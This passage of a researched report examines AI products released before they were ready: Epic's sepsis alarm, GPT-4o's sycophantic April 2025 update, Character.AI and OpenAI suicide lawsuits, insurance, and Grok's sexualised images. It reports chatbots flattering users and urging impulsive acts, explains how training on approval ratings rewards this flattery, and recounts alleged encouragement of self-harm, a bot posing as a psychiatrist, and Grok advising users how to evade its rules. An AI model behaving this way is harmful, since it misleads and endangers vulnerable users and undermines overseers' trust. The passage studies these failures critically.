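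The 183 patients are the same five per 1,000. Finding them early could justify many unnecessary checks, though staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each one. But Epic can't easily cite this benefit and also argue that the threshold was too low, because a higher threshold would have caught fewer of the 183. The threshold also doesn't explain the low AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients regardless of the threshold a hospital picks.

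Most of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan research, explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. He thought the company had analysed a question of little use to a hospital, though he didn't think its analysis was wrong.

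A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults shows how much the timing of the predictions matters. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. Some of those predictions came after doctors had begun treatment, when the patient's record already contained strong hints of sepsis. According to Dutta and colleagues, the same study found an AUC of 0.62 in its baseline analysis and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when it used only predictions made before treatment.

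In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, an Epic spokesperson also said that after the alarm was introduced, sepsis mortality fell by 22% at Prisma Health and deaths fell by 7% at Yale. If the alarm caused these falls, they would matter more than any AUC. But a hospital that installs an alarm usually pays more attention to sepsis, and it may start to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive. Dutta and colleagues know of only one published study that suggests Epic's model improved outcomes, and they think the study has a high potential for this kind of bias.

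Epic's figures seem to have been accurate, but for an easier task than the one hospitals cared about, so the company probably didn't hide a fault it knew about. It also isn't clear that the alarm was unready, since doctors could ignore it and nobody has measured how many patients it helped or hurt. But the case does show that hospitals adopted the alarm without knowing how well it did the task they cared about or whether it helped patients.

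### Why hospitals adopted it

The alarm was easy for hospitals to get. More than half of American hospitals and health systems already used Epic's records software, so they could switch the alarm on without connecting a new product to their data. Epic says it didn't charge for the alarm. Hospitals also wanted to do something about sepsis because federal agencies judge them on it.

Some hospitals also had a financial reason to adopt the alarm. In July 2021 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms and making other technical upgrades. The payments came through the Honor Roll, a programme Epic started in 2017. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary, and that although it required a model for predicting sepsis, hospitals could use another company's or one they had built themselves.

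Epic's answer weakens the accusation but doesn't refute it. If a hospital needs some sepsis model to get the money, the free one already in its records system is the obvious choice. But the payments also covered upgrades unrelated to sepsis, so we can't tell how many hospitals adopted the alarm because of the payments. Glenn Cohen, a health law scholar at Harvard, raised the separate problem that Epic advertised its adoption rates while paying for adoption. A hospital that can't judge a product itself may reasonably look at what other hospitals use, but their choices are a poorer guide if they were paid to make them.

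Epic still runs the Honor Roll. Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* reports grants of $755,000 to FMOL Health in Louisiana and $418,000 to Temple Health in Philadelphia. The Honor Roll's criteria are now broad categories such as patient experience, population health and "staying current".

It was hard to judge how well the alarm worked. Epic said customers had "complete transparency" into the model, but it didn't publish the documentation, so outside researchers couldn't examine it. Customers who read it would have seen an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but they would have had to ask how Epic defined sepsis to see the problem. A hospital could instead test the model on its own past patients, but it would have had to work out which of them had had sepsis and when it began, then compare that with thousands of scores. STAT found that some hospitals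 benefited from the model after refining it, but that this took at least a year.

Hospitals also couldn't rely on Michigan's results, because even a perfect test at one hospital wouldn't show how well the model would work at another. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals, which found that the model's performance varied with the hospital.

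No regulator checked the model first, either. Wong and colleagues attribute hospitals' wide use of such algorithms to easy integration and "loose federal regulations," as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices, first cleared an AI tool for detecting sepsis in 2024, and that tool came from a company other than Epic, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. Transparency*.

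### The redesigned model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses a more flexible statistical method and a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it on its own patients. Epic now also agrees with the critics' main recommendation, local validation. In 2026 it told Vaidya, a journalist who covers health technology, that this was consistent with the guidance it gives customers.

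The new version is clearly better. Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 paper, tested it with a different group at four health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 visits and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, running in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84.

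False alarms are still a problem, more so at some hospitals than others. On the study's figures, if each hospital set its threshold to catch 60% of cases, MetroHealth in Cleveland would get about 50 alerts per 1,000 visits, including 11 for patients with sepsis. The University of Michigan would get about 190 alerts, including 25 for patients with sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% also ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get many more false alarms than it expected. These figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count came back, because the model is unreliable for them. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

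Dutta and colleagues tested the new model as a careful buyer would. Their employer, Mass General Brigham, ran the model at its nine hospitals for more than five months in 2024 without showing doctors the patients' scores. Over 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis they used. With a threshold chosen to balance misses against false alarms, the model detected 82% of sepsis cases under the definition it was trained on, typically 3.4 hours ahead. It also flagged 21% of all patients, and nearly nine in ten of those didn't have sepsis.

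Unlike the old version, the new one did about as well on predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures as it did overall. But its AUC fell to 0.75 on predictions made before they ordered a lactate test, another early sign that they suspect sepsis. Neither study measured whether the alarm saved lives.

Many hospitals have been slow to switch to the new version. Epic reported that in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. That was four years after the first Michigan study, and further tests had also gone badly. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the old version caught only 14.7% of cases at two county emergency departments in Texas.

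The University of Michigan used the old version for live alerts until it installed the replacement in November 2024, so its own researchers' published finding wasn't enough to make it drop the product. The other three health systems in the 2026 study also used the old version for live alerts until they replaced it. Michigan's doctors may have considered a weak alarm better than none, or the hospital may have found a way to make the alerts less disruptive.

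### What American rules require

A 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the doctor must be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software. Until recently the FDA also held that the exemption didn't cover software for time-critical decisions, which would seem to include sepsis alarms.

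On 6 January 2026 the FDA dropped that position. A year earlier, it had defended its stricter reading when it rejected a petition against it (Health Law Advisor, *Stranger Things*). The new guidance also leaves out a discussion of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily (JD Supra, *Deregulation" on the Menu*). The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual.

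This doesn't automatically exempt sepsis alarms. To be exempt, an alarm must still let a doctor review the reasons for its advice, which is difficult when its score combines many decision trees, as in Epic's new version. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington doesn't see the revision as a fundamental deregulatory shift. But the revision removes the two objections that applied most directly to this kind of alarm.

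Disclosure rules may also get weaker. Since the start of 2025, companies that want federal certification for their records software have had to give details of the predictive tools they supply with it, in what officials call a "model card". In December 2025 the office that runs the certification proposed to abolish the cards. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. The comment period closed in February 2026, and in August the government's page still described the change as a proposal.

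The office may be right, since a card listing Epic's original AUC would have misled hospitals as much as the company's own documentation did. A hospital could have spotted the fault without a year of work if such a card had also stated how Epic defined sepsis and whether it had counted predictions made after treatment began.

Neither rule requires hospitals to test the tools they install. Citing a 2025 survey of American hospitals, Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* adds that no one has to report to a central body when faulty AI leads to poor care, so other hospitals may never learn of one hospital's bad experience.

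### When a business customer is an effective check

Expertise helps a buyer only if the product's failures are visible. If billing software sends out the wrong invoices, a hospital hears about it within days. When a sepsis alarm fails to go off, doctors notice the patient's illness late, which also happened sometimes before the hospital had an alarm. The staff see every false alarm, but they don't discover a miss unless somebody searches the records for it.

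The hospital also has to gain enough from testing the software to justify the cost. It pays for the test, while much of the harm from a missed case falls on the patient, who is unlikely to know that the software should have raised an alert. Other hospitals and Epic can learn from a published result without paying for it. Unlike most hospitals, Michigan had researchers who wanted to publish anyway.

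Finally, the buyer needs a way to act on what it finds. A hospital can switch off one alarm, but replacing its records system to punish Epic would cost far more than the alarm is worth, so Epic had little reason to fear losing customers over the alarm. Epic may well have redesigned the model because of the Michigan study, since the new version fixed several of the faults critics had identified. By then, hospitals had been using the original for four years.

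Business customers are most likely to stop an unready product when they can try it on their own data before relying on it, as Mass General Brigham did, and can refuse it without losing anything else they need. A large hospital system can arrange such a trial, but a small one mostly has to trust the seller or other hospitals, which may not have tested the product either.

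## Chatbots and vulnerable users: GPT-4o and Character.AI

Hospitals couldn't easily see when the sepsis alarm failed. The problem is different with chatbots that people use for company or personal advice, because users may enjoy the fault. A chatbot that always agrees with you is pleasant to talk to, so you come back, and the company counts you as a satisfied customer. If the agreement feeds a delusion or suicidal thoughts, the company may still see only that you spent a lot of time with its product.

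The optimistic view relies on customers leaving when a product is bad for them. With this kind of fault, they may stay longer.

### GPT-4o's hurried launch

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and it remained ChatGPT's main model for about 15 months. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported employees' complaints that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

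If these accounts are right, competition with Google probably shortened the testing. But longer testing might not have prevented the harms that people later blamed on GPT-4o. The rushed tests covered dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and another month of them might have revealed nothing about how the model responds to a lonely teenager over hundreds of conversations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users.

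### Why approval ratings favour flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a model trained on human approval can learn to exploit quirks in people's judgement instead of giving better answers.

Suppose a hundred users ask a chatbot about their plans, and thirty of the plans are bad. An honest model praises the seventy good plans and criticises the rest. If 80% of users who hear praise click thumbs-up, but only 50% of those who hear criticism do, the honest model gets 71 thumbs-up, while a model that praises every plan gets 80. Training the model to earn more thumbs-up will therefore push it towards praising everything, even though thirty people get bad advice.

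Users rate the chatbot's answer before they have tried the plan, so their ratings can't reflect how the plan turned out. A trial that compares two versions of the model by the same ratings will also favour the more flattering one. The company would then see good results in both training and testing because the ratings reward flattery.

Researchers have found this pattern in experiments. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people's ratings favoured answers that matched the user's views, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), people talked to a chatbot about their personal conflicts. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also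 rated the answers more highly and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

### The update of April 2025

OpenAI updates GPT-4o's personality by training the model further. The model answers sample questions, and OpenAI scores the answers using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

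The new model did well in offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style, and didn't specifically mention sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the tests it required before launch measured sycophancy.

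OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over its testers' vague misgivings and began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

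OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, on 2 May, disclosed the testers' concerns and said the decision to launch was wrong. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the testers. That seems a little harsh, since a company that stopped for every vague concern would release very little. OpenAI made a worse mistake by not having a test for a risk it knew about.

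The update was probably unready by the definition used here, even if it did only modest harm. People already had a version of GPT-4o that was nearly as good and flattered them less, so they would have lost very little by waiting a few more weeks.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to publish each update's known limitations. The post named no outsider who would check whether OpenAI kept these commitments.

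The speed of the rollback supports the optimistic view, but the fault was unusually easy to notice and fix. Milder flattery was popular. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days and didn't retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. Some people surely preferred GPT-4o for good reasons, such as its writing style, and by the end only about 0.1% of users chose it each day. Still, OpenAI had tried to withdraw a model it considered more sycophantic than GPT-5, and customers pressed it to bring that model back.

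### Character.AI and the death of Sewell Setzer

Character.AI went further than ChatGPT by making relationships with chatbots its product. Its users create chatbot characters, give each one a name, voice and personality, and can publish them for others to talk to. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google researchers, founded the company in 2021. They wanted users to decide what the service was for, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*. Many users, including many children, treated the characters as friends, therapists or romantic partners.

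Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots, including one based on a *Game of Thrones* character. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn her son into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. She also alleged that the company had released a defective product without adequate protection for children.

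Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. If that were right, the company would have a strong defence against claims over its chatbots' output, however harmful. Google argued that it hadn't built the product.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also ruled that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. She didn't decide whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

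No jury decided the case, because Character.AI and Google settled it in January 2026. dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) reports five settlements that year, and the companies didn't disclose the amounts. The families avoided a trial, but other companies, their investors and their insurers learned little about what such a death might cost them. The speech ruling isn't binding on other courts, and no appeals court reviewed it.

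State governments have also sued Character.AI. Kentucky sued in January 2026 and released a fuller version of its complaint in October. The complaint describes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves, though The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* notes that the circumstances are unclear. The complaint also describes a March 2025 email in which a user reported such a conversation to the company's help centre. If the email is genuine, the company received it five months after Garcia sued. Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number.

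Character.AI began showing some users a suicide-prevention message in October 2024 and introduced a separate model for teenagers that December. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18, and did so by 25 November. The company said it had acted after news reports and questions from regulators.

### What the bankruptcy left behind

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The bankruptcy could look like the market and the courts removing a careless company, as the optimistic view predicts.

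A simpler explanation is that Character.AI's computing costs exceeded its revenue, so it would have lost money even with no staff and no lawsuits. Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment* (2026), a Romanian report on the court papers, says the company spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August 2026, or about $7 million a month. Its revenue had grown to only about $5.3 million by August. Possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators may also have made it harder to raise money, since a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists them alongside the high costs, but we can't tell how much they mattered.

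The bankruptcy also shows how little a failed AI company may have left for the people it hurt. Character.AI was once worth more than $1 billion. On 2 December it announced that Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave, had won the auction for its app and business. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* values the bid at $32 million, including the parts not paid in cash. Disney is to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims.

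Together, the two sales would raise $44.7 million in cash. The jury in the Key Largo case ordered Tesla to pay about that much in compensation for a single crash, not counting punitive damages. Character.AI's other creditors are also seeking payment. Character.AI had reached the judgment-proof limit described earlier, at which a larger penalty no longer deters.

Character.AI's founders and early investors did much better. In August 2024, after Setzer's death but before his mother sued, Google licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders in a deal reported at $2.7 billion. Much of that money reportedly went to buy out shareholders. Google's involvement also gave the families who later sued a second defendant, one with plenty of money.

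The restrictions on minors may not survive the sale. In October, 40 state attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the restrictions were voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The court appointed an independent ombudsman to review what would happen to users' private conversations. In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale, saying the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026).

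*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) promises that the buyer will not receive accounts or data of users under 18 and will maintain the company's safety standards. It doesn't mention a legal duty to keep the ban on open-ended chat. The sale still needed a judge's approval, with a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December and completion expected around the end of the month.

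### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had been using GPT-4o, but the sycophantic update came two weeks after his death, so it can't have contributed.

His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's plans and gave him information about methods, and that OpenAI designed a defective product, put profit ahead of children's safety and failed to warn parents. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It blames his "misuse" of the product and says he broke terms of service that forbid asking about suicide. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI also says he had had suicidal thoughts since age 11,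 that people he turned to ignored him, and that the complaint quotes his conversations selectively. OpenAI states in its filing that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

The argument about earlier suicidal thoughts seems stronger than the one about the terms of service. Suicide usually has several causes, and the family will have to show that ChatGPT's design was one of them. OpenAI also called Adam's use unforeseeable, but it wrote in its account of the April update that it tests its models' answers to questions about suicide before launch, so it must have foreseen that users would ask such questions.

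Other families have made similar claims. Seven more lawsuits followed in California in November 2025. In May 2026, the parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose at 19, sued OpenAI over advice ChatGPT gave him about drugs. They say an earlier version of ChatGPT refused to help him, but the answers changed after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. They accuse the company of rushing out GPT-4o to compete with Google. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the version he used is no longer available and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. The parents also cite a California law that bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI acted on its own.

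In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued OpenAI over his death that April. They say that he had no history of mental illness, that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that ChatGPT did not alert them or the authorities (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). They want OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe for them. OpenAI has attributed Adam Raine's death to an existing illness, but it will find that argument harder to make about Mathias if a court accepts his parents' account of his health.

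Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, four months after Florida did. They mainly accuse the company of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't, which may be easier to prove than that the chatbot caused a particular death. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states also treat sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as ways of keeping users engaged and dependent. By OpenAI's account, it removed the flattery introduced in the April update as soon as it noticed, which suggests carelessness more than a plan. But training a model on what users like can produce one that keeps them hooked, whether or not anyone intended it.

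None of these suits appears to have reached a verdict by December 2026. California's courts have grouped many of the private suits into a single proceeding, while the states' suits are going ahead separately in nine state courts. New suits are still being filed. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued in late October, alleging that ChatGPT had planned how she should reduce the medication that was keeping her alive.

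We can't judge from the number of lawsuits whether ChatGPT makes suicide more common. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is more than a million people a week. The worldwide suicide rate is roughly nine per 100,000 people a year, so about 70,000 of those users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some would have talked to it beforehand, and it may have persuaded other users to get help. A court can still find that a defect contributed to a particular death, because it has the record of the conversations and doesn't have to decide whether ChatGPT raises the overall suicide rate.

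### Regulators and age checks

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The companies included Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI, the maker of Grok. The FTC also asked how they make money from users' engagement. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the companies had to provide information but didn't have to change their products.

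California went further with SB 243, a law signed in October 2025 that took effect at the start of 2026. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, and to tell people they are talking to software if they might otherwise be misled. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

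The word "knows" is a weakness in this law, because a company that never asks users their age has fewer duties than one that checks. Checking can also drive customers away. The lawsuits create the opposite incentive, because the states accuse OpenAI of doing too little to find out which of its users are children.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and giving those who seem to be under 18 a more restricted version. Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can prove their age. Character.AI also estimates ages and has an outside company check some users. These estimates will miss some children and annoy some adults. Neither company used them when Setzer and Raine died.

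### How long the changes took

| Case | First harm the company could have known about | Main change | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's April update | Complaints from users, from 25 April 2025 | Return to the old version from 28 April 2025 | Three days |
| Adam Raine and ChatGPT | Death in April 2025, lawsuit in August | Parental controls in September 2025 | Five and a half months after the death, one after the lawsuit |
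| Sewell Setzer and Character.AI | Death in February 2024, lawsuit in October | No open-ended chat for minors from November 2025 | 21 months after the death, 13 after the lawsuit |

For the two deaths, it is probably fairer to measure response time from the lawsuits, since a company may not hear of a death until the family sues. Even so, Character.AI took more than a year after Garcia's suit to make its main change. That change required it to turn away some of its most devoted users, while OpenAI could undo the April update with almost no loss because the old version was ready and most people preferred it.

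Both companies changed their products before any court had ordered them to pay damages, so the threat of liability may have prompted the changes. But the lawsuits also brought publicity, and regulators and legislators became involved at about the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### Could insurers do better?

Suppose a chatbot company has a 2% chance each year of facing $100 million in claims. An insurer would charge at least $2 million a year to cover that risk. If age checks halved the risk and the insurer cut the premium by $1 million, the company would save money as long as the checks cost less than $1 million a year. Because the premium is due every year, managers will notice it even if they ignore an unlikely lawsuit several years away.

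The insurer needs a reasonable estimate of the risk, though. Chatbot risk is hard to estimate because the settlements are secret and there have been no verdicts. One change to a model can also affect hundreds of millions of people at once, and an insurer can survive many unrelated claims more easily than thousands with the same cause.

Some insurers have responded by trying to limit their coverage of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from certain policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company whose policy excludes these claims has to pay them itself, which should make it more careful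 if it has the money. If it doesn't, the victims bear the loss, and no insurer is checking what the company does.

Others have started selling specialised cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. It is mainly useful to businesses that deploy someone else's chatbot. The largest developers need much more cover. Sources told the Financial Times in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, but another source said the amount was much lower.

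Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else will pay for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm overall despite it. Insurers can make a customer pay part of each claim, base the premium on the customer's risk, inspect its safety practices, or refuse to cover it. They can also fail to do these things well, for example by charging too little to win business from other insurers.

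Trout argues that insurance can help most where other incentives are weakest, such as when a firm couldn't pay for the harm it might cause or when its managers are too optimistic about a rare disaster. He thinks it can help less with ordinary product accidents, because customers and courts already give the seller a reason to be careful. Sycophancy seems to be an exception, since it is an ordinary product fault that customers may reward.

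Trout recommends a law requiring companies that build the most capable AI systems to buy catastrophe insurance. He thinks a single specialised insurer should provide it, ideally one that the developers own jointly. Developers then couldn't shop around for the least demanding insurer. Because they would share the losses, each would also have a reason to care about the others' safety. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. He also thinks the arrangement would work best if the law made developers liable whether or not they had been negligent.

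Trout doesn't expect this to happen without government action. A firm that can't pay for a disaster has little reason to buy insurance against it, because the insurance would mostly protect other people. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he says it didn't fund the research.

His proposal deliberately covers only catastrophes, not routine risks. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would presumably be left to ordinary liability insurance, from which some insurers are now trying to exclude AI.

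## Grok's sexualised images and the response of regulators

In January 2026, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was posting sexualised pictures of real people on X, the social network xAI also owned. Anyone on X could see the pictures, so xAI did not need a lawsuit to learn that its product was causing harm.

Grok had caused a public scandal before. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a software change that had led Grok to copy the tone of users' extremist posts for about 16 hours. On 9 July xAI released a new model, Grok 4, but it didn't publish a report on the model's safety tests until 20 August. On 14 July the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same maximum it offered Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The department had presumably negotiated the contract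 before the posts, but it went ahead after them.

### What people did with the editing tool

In late December 2025, xAI opened Grok's image tools to everyone on X. Users could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Many people asked it to undress women, and some asked it to undress children.

Use rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account over nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. They used one AI model to find images containing women among 525,000 of the images and another to classify whether those were sexual, and people checked a selection. The Times estimated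 that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted men and children and covered 11 days. It examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million and classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about three million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images that seemed to show children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the difficulty of judging someone's age from an AI-made picture adds further uncertainty.

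Neither study measured how many images were illegal. The center's definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so some of the three million were probably harmless pictures that adults had made of themselves. The center also isn't neutral about X, since Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech, though a judge dismissed the case. But even if only a tenth of the newspaper's 1.8 million images showed real women who hadn't agreed to them, Grok was still posting 20,000 such images a day.

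xAI had good reason to expect this. Apps that undress people in photographs already existed, and xAI advertised a "spicy mode" for sexual content. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, describes a lawsuit in which Virginia quotes Grok's published instructions. They allegedly told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" didn't necessarily mean that someone was underage.

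European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) notes that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. It also cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. xAI should have tested before the launch whether Grok would undress people in photographs, though this evidence doesn't prove that anyone there foresaw millions of sexualised images.

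The tool was unready by the definition used here. xAI announced a block on such images about two weeks after the surge began, so it could have launched the tool a few weeks later with the block in place and kept most of the benefit. Much of the harm fell on people who had never used Grok.

### Whether the limits worked

In early January, Grok's account posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards", according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. The chatbot writes its own posts, so it is unclear whether anyone at the company approved the wording. Musk put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

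On 8 January X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still generate them, and Virginia later argued that the change "simply made that generation profitable". On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer generate, for any user, images of real people in revealing clothes.

The second limit only partly worked. A week later, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still made sexual content in private. In February, Reuters got sexualised images from Grok even after telling it that the people shown hadn't consented. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* reports that investigators for Virginia's attorney general found Grok applying its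 rules inconsistently and sometimes advising users how to get round them.

X was also slow to remove images Grok had posted. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images* reports that Virginia alleges nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children in the center's study were still public at least a week after the center identified them.

The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, gave a more favourable account in October 2026, saying that xAI had also restricted the app and website in January so that users couldn't generate images of real people in revealing clothing. The restriction may have covered only Britain, started after the Times looked, or not worked well. The number of public images had certainly fallen within two weeks. Private images kept being made for longer, perhaps because outsiders couldn't see them.

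### xAI's defence

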